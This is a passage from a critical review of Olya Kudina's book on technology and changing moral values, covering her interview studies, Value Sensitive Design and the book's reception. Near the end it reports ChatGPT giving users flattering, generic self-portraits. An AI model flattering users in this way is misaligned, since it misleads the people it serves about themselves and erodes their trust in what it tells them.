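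Kudina found five themes in the interviews. All seven participants talked about good parenthood, which they thought involved accepting whatever child arrives. Six talked about sex and gender, and many feared that parents who had chosen a girl or a boy would have fixed expectations of how the child should behave. Some saw the chip as part of growing pressure to have a perfect life. "It's like you have to sketch your entire life," said Melanie. Others thought it interfered with nature, and Anouk asked, "May we really determine everything?" The fifth theme was how much choice a liberal society should allow.

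Most of the seven participants did not want the chip introduced. This fits the results of a survey the Rathenau Institute commissioned in 1996, in which 78% of Dutch respondents condemned sex selection for non-medical reasons. Kudina mentions the survey but does not use it as a baseline, and her sample was too small for that. The survey still shows that people in the Netherlands had firm views on sex selection long before there was a chip.

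### Four people on the limits of choice

Kudina gives fuller extracts for liberalism than for the other themes. Three participants brought up assisted dying when they considered the chip. At the time, Dutch politicians were debating whether people who were tired of life but not ill should be able to get help to die.

Matthias thought that parliament might well legalise sex selection, since the Christian parties had grown weaker and there was almost a majority for letting people ask to die once they reached a certain age. He thought a country "that easy about death" might accept sex selection too. But the comparison made him uneasy, because someone who asks to die already exists and decides for themselves, whereas the parents would be deciding for a person who does not exist yet.

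Hendriks made the same distinction more firmly. He thought it very important that society not stop people from having an abortion or ending their lives. But with sex selection, he said, "you're actually not choosing for yourself", so other people's opinions matter more. He did not think liberalism meant being free in every respect.

Paul drew the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. He would not use the chip himself, but he thought people who found it important should have the chance. He said that old people in poor health must be able to end their lives, and that "this one must be possible also".

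Lucy did not like the idea of forbidding people something they really wanted, but she concluded that parents should have "as little choice about what you're getting" as possible. She thought being a good parent meant accepting uncertainty, and she valued this more than freedom of choice.

Kudina says that most of the participants redefined the scope of liberalism in light of the chip. A simpler reading is that they applied ideas they already had. Matthias and Hendriks both rely on the long-standing liberal distinction between choices that affect only the chooser and choices that affect somebody else. Paul twice applies a rule about respecting what matters to people, and Lucy ranks two values she holds. The participants disagree with each other, but in the extracts nobody gives up a view they held at the start.

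Kudina's reading has some merit, however. Hendriks began by saying "It's really hard", and he may not have known the exact limits of his liberalism until he had to decide about the chip. Value dynamism requires only that someone reinterprets a value for one situation. The interviews may well contain examples of that, but they do not show that the chip changed what liberalism means to anyone.

Kudina might have learned more by arguing with her interviewees. Sorting sperm does not change the sex of a particular child, because a different sperm would produce a different child, so it is doubtful that the parents are choosing anything for the person Hendriks had in mind. If Kudina had put this to him, he would have had to drop his objection or find another basis for it, perhaps in the attitude of parents who want to choose. Either response would have shown how firmly he held the distinction. Kudina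 suggests "moral provocations" as a way to get people thinking about a new technology, but the published extracts contain only gentle questions.

Melanie thought her own values might change. She said that in twenty years choosing a boy or a girl might be completely normal, and she might wonder, "Huh, have I ever said that?" Her prediction may be shrewd. Kudina grants that some of the changes people anticipate will never happen, and says she is more interested in how they reason now. But to find out whether anyone's values had changed, she would have to interview the same people again. With only seven of them, that would not take much work, though it would be more informative with a product they could buy in the meantime.

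### The farmer's third bull calf

The book's best evidence of change is a story about cattle that Hendriks told Kudina, laughing, before his interview had properly begun. His parents were devout Christians with a farm, where female calves were worth far more than males. When sex selection for cattle became available, they said they would never use it, because it would be "messing up God's plan". Then his father got three male calves in a row. His parents thought perhaps they could try it for one cow, and later for two.

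This case has much of what the two studies lack. The technology was real, the parents used it, and their attitude changed over time in response to events on the farm. Kudina thinks it illustrates moral hermeneutics exceptionally clearly. She describes the parents as moving towards a new balance between profit on one side and naturalness and religious guidance on the other.

But a new balance is not necessarily a new meaning. The parents may have come to believe that God leaves such matters to farmers, in which case their idea of God's plan had changed. Or they may have still believed that sex selection was wrong and done it anyway because they needed the money. That would be a familiar kind of compromise, in which the technology's role was to provide the temptation. Hendriks's account, which is second-hand and partly humorous, fits both explanations. It would help to know what his parents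 now say about the neighbours who still refuse to use the method, and what they would think of a couple who used it to choose a daughter.

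## Evaluating technology when values shift, and the book's reception

Suppose Hendriks's parents really did change their idea of God's plan. Choosing the sex of a calf would then be meddling by their old values but sensible farming by their new ones. Under Kudina's theory, this problem is general, because if technologies can alter the values people use to judge them, it is unclear which values people should use.

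### The Collingridge dilemma and its ethical version

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows how it will affect society. Once its effects are clear, it is difficult to change because so many people depend on it. Mobile phones, for example, led people to expect each other to be available at any time, an effect that regulators could hardly have foreseen in 1990 and could hardly undo now.

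Kudina adds an ethical version, which she first published with Verbeek in *Ethics from Within*. Early on, people judge a technology by values that it may later change. Once they can see its effects, it may already have changed the values they judge it by. She mentions the contraceptive pill, which loosened the connection between sex and reproduction and so made room for new attitudes to homosexuality. Someone who assessed the pill by the sexual morality of 1960 might have counted those attitudes as a harm, while many people today would count them as a benefit.

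The ethical version contains two problems. Kudina concentrates on the first, which is that people don't know how values will develop. The second is that even someone who knew what people will value would still have to decide whether they will be right to value it. If a Dutch minister knew that Melanie was right, and that in twenty years parents would think nothing of choosing a boy or a girl, the minister could allow the chip because nobody would mind in the end, or forbid it because it would make parents less willing to accept whatever child they have.

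### Arriving "just in time"

Kudina compares two existing ways of dealing with the lack of knowledge. Swierstra and his colleagues write "technomoral scenarios", stories about how a technology and people's morals might develop together. They begin with current moral views, work out which ones the technology could unsettle, and imagine how people might settle them again. Kudina thinks the scenarios are good at provoking debate, but they are often set in the distant future and focus more on the outcome of moral change than on how it happens.

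Van de Poel doubts that anyone can predict such things well enough to base decisions on the predictions. He points to the Fukushima nuclear accident and the unexpected effects of smartphones. He would treat each new technology as an experiment on society and ask the people in charge to meet a list of ethical conditions. Kudina replies that even a responsible experimenter needs some idea of what is likely to happen.

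Kudina instead proposes studying people who are discussing or trying out a technology shortly before its wide release. By listening to how they already talk about privacy or parenthood, she hopes to make "modest" forecasts of how these values might shift. She calls this approach "just in time", unlike other ethical assessments, which come too early or too late.

Neither of Kudina's own studies had quite that timing. She collected the Google Glass comments at a good moment, while Google was still testing the device, but the journal article came out only in 2019, long after the company had withdrawn Glass for redesign. Her study of the sex selection chip came too early, with no launch in sight. A company that wanted such a study could certainly do it faster, so the timing is a weakness of her demonstration more than of the idea.

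The method is less certain to have caught the changes that matter most. In interviews about the pill in the late 1950s, people would probably have talked a good deal about marriage, religion and promiscuity. Few are likely to have said that the pill would change how people saw homosexuality, because that change depended on several others happening first. Kudina says that explaining how her escape from the dilemma would work in practice is beyond the scope of the book. Her method can still give a detailed picture of people's concerns shortly before a launch, which is useful even if their values later develop differently.

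### The charge of relativism

Theories on which values change have long faced the problem about standards. Kudina quotes the philosopher Joseph Pitt, who calls it a "standard worry" and phrases it as "Aren't we doomed to relativism?" She says people should not dismiss it lightly but thinks it is unwarranted in her case.

Kudina replies that values arise from people's dealings with their surroundings, so they have a basis in experience and are more than personal taste. She repeats Dewey's complaint that fixed values are too remote from life. She also says that different manifestations of the same value show it developing, which does not mean that "anything goes".

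This is a reasonable answer to the objection that she reduces values to preferences. A host who secretly films guests does not respect their privacy merely by deciding that filming is respectful, since the guests' experience counts too. But it does not answer a more serious form of relativism, in which each society's values are right for that society. Two countries could have ideas of privacy that work equally well in daily life and still disagree about police cameras on every street. Kudina's reply gives them no way to decide who is right. Pointing out the faults of objectivism does not solve this problem, since both theories could be unsatisfactory.

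The word "development" also suggests improvement, and Kudina does not say what a change for the worse would look like. Her phrase "the same value" could help, because if something about privacy stays constant, people could ask which manifestation serves it best. But she would then have to say what stays constant, which would bring her closer to the universal values she distrusts.

### Telling a better change from a worse one

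After a few years with glass office doors, employees might no longer mind being watched and might think that privacy at work only means not having colleagues read their email. They may have learned that openness is pleasant and that they had been too guarded. Or they may have stopped wanting something they could not have, which philosophers call an adaptive preference. A description of how their idea of privacy developed could be much the same in both cases.

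Dewey's approach offers a test. If values are devices for moral inquiry, as van de Poel and Kudina hold, one can ask whether a revised value serves that inquiry better than the old one. The right to be forgotten seems to pass, since it gave people a way to describe a harm that enthusiasm for unlimited memory had obscured.

The office case is harder. If the test is whether the original discomfort has gone, the employees' new idea of privacy passes just as easily. A follower of Dewey would answer that one must also look at the consequences, such as whether staff now avoid difficult conversations or have stopped bringing complaints to each other. This is a better test, but somebody still has to decide whether candid conversation matters more than benefits like being able to see who is free for a meeting.

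That need not be a vicious circle, because people can hold some values steady while they examine others. They could ask whether the employees knew what they were giving up, whether they could have refused, and whether the people being watched had as much say as the people watching. Kudina lists similar conditions in an endnote, but only when describing van de Poel's social experiments. His sixteen conditions include informing the people affected, letting them withdraw, and having a body with democratic legitimacy approve the experiment.

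Applied to changes in values, these conditions would supply some of what Kudina's theory lacks. For example, office staff who cannot withdraw from the glass doors would have a reason to distrust their new contentment. Another of van de Poel's conditions, that any harm be reversible, would be awkward to apply, since people whose values have changed may not want the old ones back. The conditions are themselves values, and technology might one day change them too, but nothing in Kudina's theory prevents people from relying on them for now.

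### Informing people without deciding for them

Kudina might say that all this asks too much of ethics. She follows Dewey, who thought moral theory could make a personal choice more intelligent but could not replace it. She also follows Verbeek, who did not want the ethicist to act as a "border guard" who decides which technologies to let in. In their view, ethicists should accompany the people who use, design, refuse and regulate a technology, and help them see what is at stake.

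This position follows from the rest of her theory. If people can work out what a value requires only in a particular situation, an outsider with a general principle is badly placed to tell them. The position is also practical, because designers can act on the complaints about Glass without a verdict on whether Google should sell it.

But Kudina's argument against prescription does not rule out evaluation. A doctor can say that one treatment is more dangerous and still leave the decision to the patient. Similarly, an ethicist could tell the office staff that they have lost something and let them decide what to do about the doors.

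She makes such judgements herself. When she discusses voice assistants, she asks whether it is desirable to leave teaching politeness to a machine. She also quotes, with apparent approval, a psychologist's view that children should experience the discomfort of facing an obstacle instead of getting an instant answer. That view of how children ought to grow up would be a poor one if their values could adapt to instant answers without loss.

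Her restraint also gives limited help to governments. A parliament that listened carefully to both Paul and Lucy, who disagreed about the chip, would still have to permit or forbid it. Kudina says her findings could support formal decision-making, but the book contains no procedure for weighing the concerns from the interviews.

### Value Sensitive Design

Kudina's most detailed practical advice concerns Value Sensitive Design, a method that Batya Friedman and her colleagues developed for building ethical considerations into technology from the start. Designers who use it move back and forth between three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, they work out whom the technology will affect, which values are involved and where these conflict. In the empirical one, they study how people act on those values and which ones they put first. In the technical one, they build a system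 based on the results of the other two.

Friedman and Peter Kahn also supplied a list of twelve values for designers to consider, including privacy, trust, autonomy, calmness and environmental sustainability. Friedman and her colleagues later added courtesy. They describe the list as open to revision and say their method allows universal values to take different forms in different cultures. Kudina replies that the list has priority in practice, since Friedman and Kahn say its values have a special claim on a design team's resources.

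Kudina draws on other critics who had made related points. Le Dantec and his co-authors traced the list to the culture of the American computer industry. They also thought that designers who begin with ready-made concepts are less likely to discover what users care about. Alsheikh and her colleagues studied how people in an Arab cultural setting used technology in long-distance relationships, and called for designers to understand users through the users' own priorities.

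Kudina proposes adding a study of appropriation to the conceptual and empirical investigations. Designers would interview likely users about the technology and closely analyse what a value means to them. She suggests studying the designers in the same way, to find out what they mean by "privacy". Specialists in the method usually define privacy as control over information and protect it by asking for consent. A team using this definition would overlook many of the complaints about Glass.

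Kudina credits the developers of contact-tracing apps in many countries for working hard on privacy. But the apps relied on everybody owning a smartphone and being able to use it well, which risked excluding some people. She also cites Dutch research with citizens as evidence that too much emphasis on privacy can come at the expense of solidarity. Designers might have noticed both problems sooner if they had asked more people what they wanted from the apps.

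Kudina acknowledges that the proposal has drawbacks. Designers would need training, and the interviews take a long time to analyse. Richer information about a value may also leave designers with the same trade-offs, though better understood. She is undecided about who should do the work. At first she rejects the idea of placing an ethicist in the design team, because "designers know best how to complete their own work". Later in the same chapter she mentions that a philosopher may have to be involved in some way.

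Kudina may also underestimate the usefulness of a fixed list of values. Noëmi Manders-Huits, one of the critics she cites, warns designers against treating what people value as proof of what is valuable. Designers who rely on interviews are especially likely to make this mistake when values are changing. A company that sells smart speakers might interview its customers, learn that they no longer mind a microphone in the bedroom, and conclude that it can stop worrying about privacy. If the company also had to work from a list that included privacy, it would at least have to explain that decision. The two methods seem to work best together, with designers using the list to raise questions and the interviews to learn what those questions mean to the people concerned.

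Kudina ends the book by suggesting further research. She considers culture the hardest part of moral sense-making to study, and would like to find patterns in how it affects people's values. She also suggests computer simulations of many interacting agents, which could show how individual reinterpretations add up. She has so far relied on reading comments and interviews by hand, so this would be a considerable change of method.

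### Reviews and citations

No scholarly review of the book seems to have appeared by December 2026. Searches by title, including for the journals *Techné*, *Human Studies*, *Metascience* and *Phenomenological Reviews*, turned up none. Booksellers advertise the book with endorsements that call it "groundbreaking" and "obligatory reading". Kudina's interview on the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions came out in 2021, almost two years before the book, and its page links to her dissertation and articles.

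The book has some citations. *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, a chapter in the 2024 collection *Phenomenology and the Philosophy of Technology*, lists it among works that use the school's tools and among studies of technological mediation. These passing references show that other members of the school know the book, but they don't adopt or dispute any particular claim in it.

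Some later work draws on her articles instead. *An absurdist ethics of AI* (2025), which applies Albert Camus's ideas to artificial intelligence, cites an article by Bas de Boer and Kudina on how technology changes people's view of the world. It gives the example of a driver who hits somebody on a motorway. People may blame the driver less than they would blame a pedestrian who knocked someone over, partly because a car is fast and restricts what the driver can see. This example draws on mediation theory in general and does not depend on the book's claims about the meaning of values.

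*Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (2025), from a neighbouring debate, replies to Danaher and Sætra's list of the mechanisms by which technology changes morality. It proposes adding concepts to the list, arguing that a technology's moral effects depend partly on the concepts people apply to it. Kudina is mainly interested in influence in the other direction, from technologies to the concepts people use, so the two projects could inform each other.

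Readership figures are scarce. The University of Twente records 4,870 downloads of Kudina's dissertation, but these don't measure the book's readership. The open-access library OAPEN added the book only in April 2026. Kudina also helps organise the field most likely to take up the book. According to TU Delft OPEN Publishing's *Olya Kudina*, she helped launch the *Journal of Human-Technology Relations*, which is meant to bring postphenomenologists together with researchers from other disciplines.

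### From the individual to politics

Kudina has continued to work on artificial intelligence. In *Large language models, politics, and the functionalization of language*, she and de Boer examine how chatbots affect people's ability to take part in politics, beyond the familiar concern about misinformation. Longo and Kudina (2026) make the fullest use of the book in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, a chapter due to appear in a collection on postphenomenology and artificial intelligence. The chapter extends Kudina's theory, but it is not an independent response because she co-wrote it.

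The chapter addresses whether the lemniscate applies to politics as well as to individuals, a question the book left open. Critics have long complained that postphenomenologists study one user and one device while ignoring power. David Kaplan, for instance, warned in 2009 that the approach risked being "naïve to power". Longo and Kudina answer that even a private exchange with a chatbot is collective, because the model has learned from other people's writing and users often share the results.

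Longo and Kudina begin with the common description of algorithms as black boxes and reject two assumptions they see in it. The first is that whatever is politically important about an algorithm lies hidden in its code, and the second is that the algorithm acts on people from outside. If both were true, users who could not see the code would have no political influence over the algorithm. Longo and Kudina point to drivers who learn to exploit Uber's surge pricing without seeing how it works. They also draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought political meaning arises when things appear in public and many different people judge them.

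Longo and Kudina's example is people who ask ChatGPT to describe them. A blogger named Chandler got a flattering portrait that "sounded like me without being about me". On Reddit, people compared their descriptions, and one joked that "empathetic, thoughtful, occasionally self-critical" fitted basically everyone on the site. Longo and Kudina divide the process into four movements. Users first enjoy feeling recognised, and second, they notice what is wrong and correct it. Third, they share the result with others. Fourth, they form habits and expectations over time, while the model's developers retrain it on new data.

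The Reddit joke illustrates their point well. A flattering description is easy to believe when you read it alone, but much harder to believe after you see that everyone else got the same one. But the evidence consists largely of things people chose to publish, so it shows private encounters becoming public. It would not include somebody who read the portrait, believed it and closed the window. The fourth movement would also need evidence about the same users over a longer period.

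The example doesn't fully answer the critics either. Shared meanings are part of politics, but Kaplan was also asking about economic power. Reddit users can agree that ChatGPT flatters them, but OpenAI decides whether it keeps doing so. Uber's drivers may understand the pricing well enough to exploit it and still have no say in setting it.

The use of Arendt suggests a standard that the book lacks. Longo and Kudina say algorithms can reduce the variety of perspectives people encounter and the time they have to reflect. If that is a fault, then a change in values deserves more suspicion when the technology behind it has also made disagreement harder to voice. Glass office doors might well fail this test, since they leave employees without a private place to object to them.
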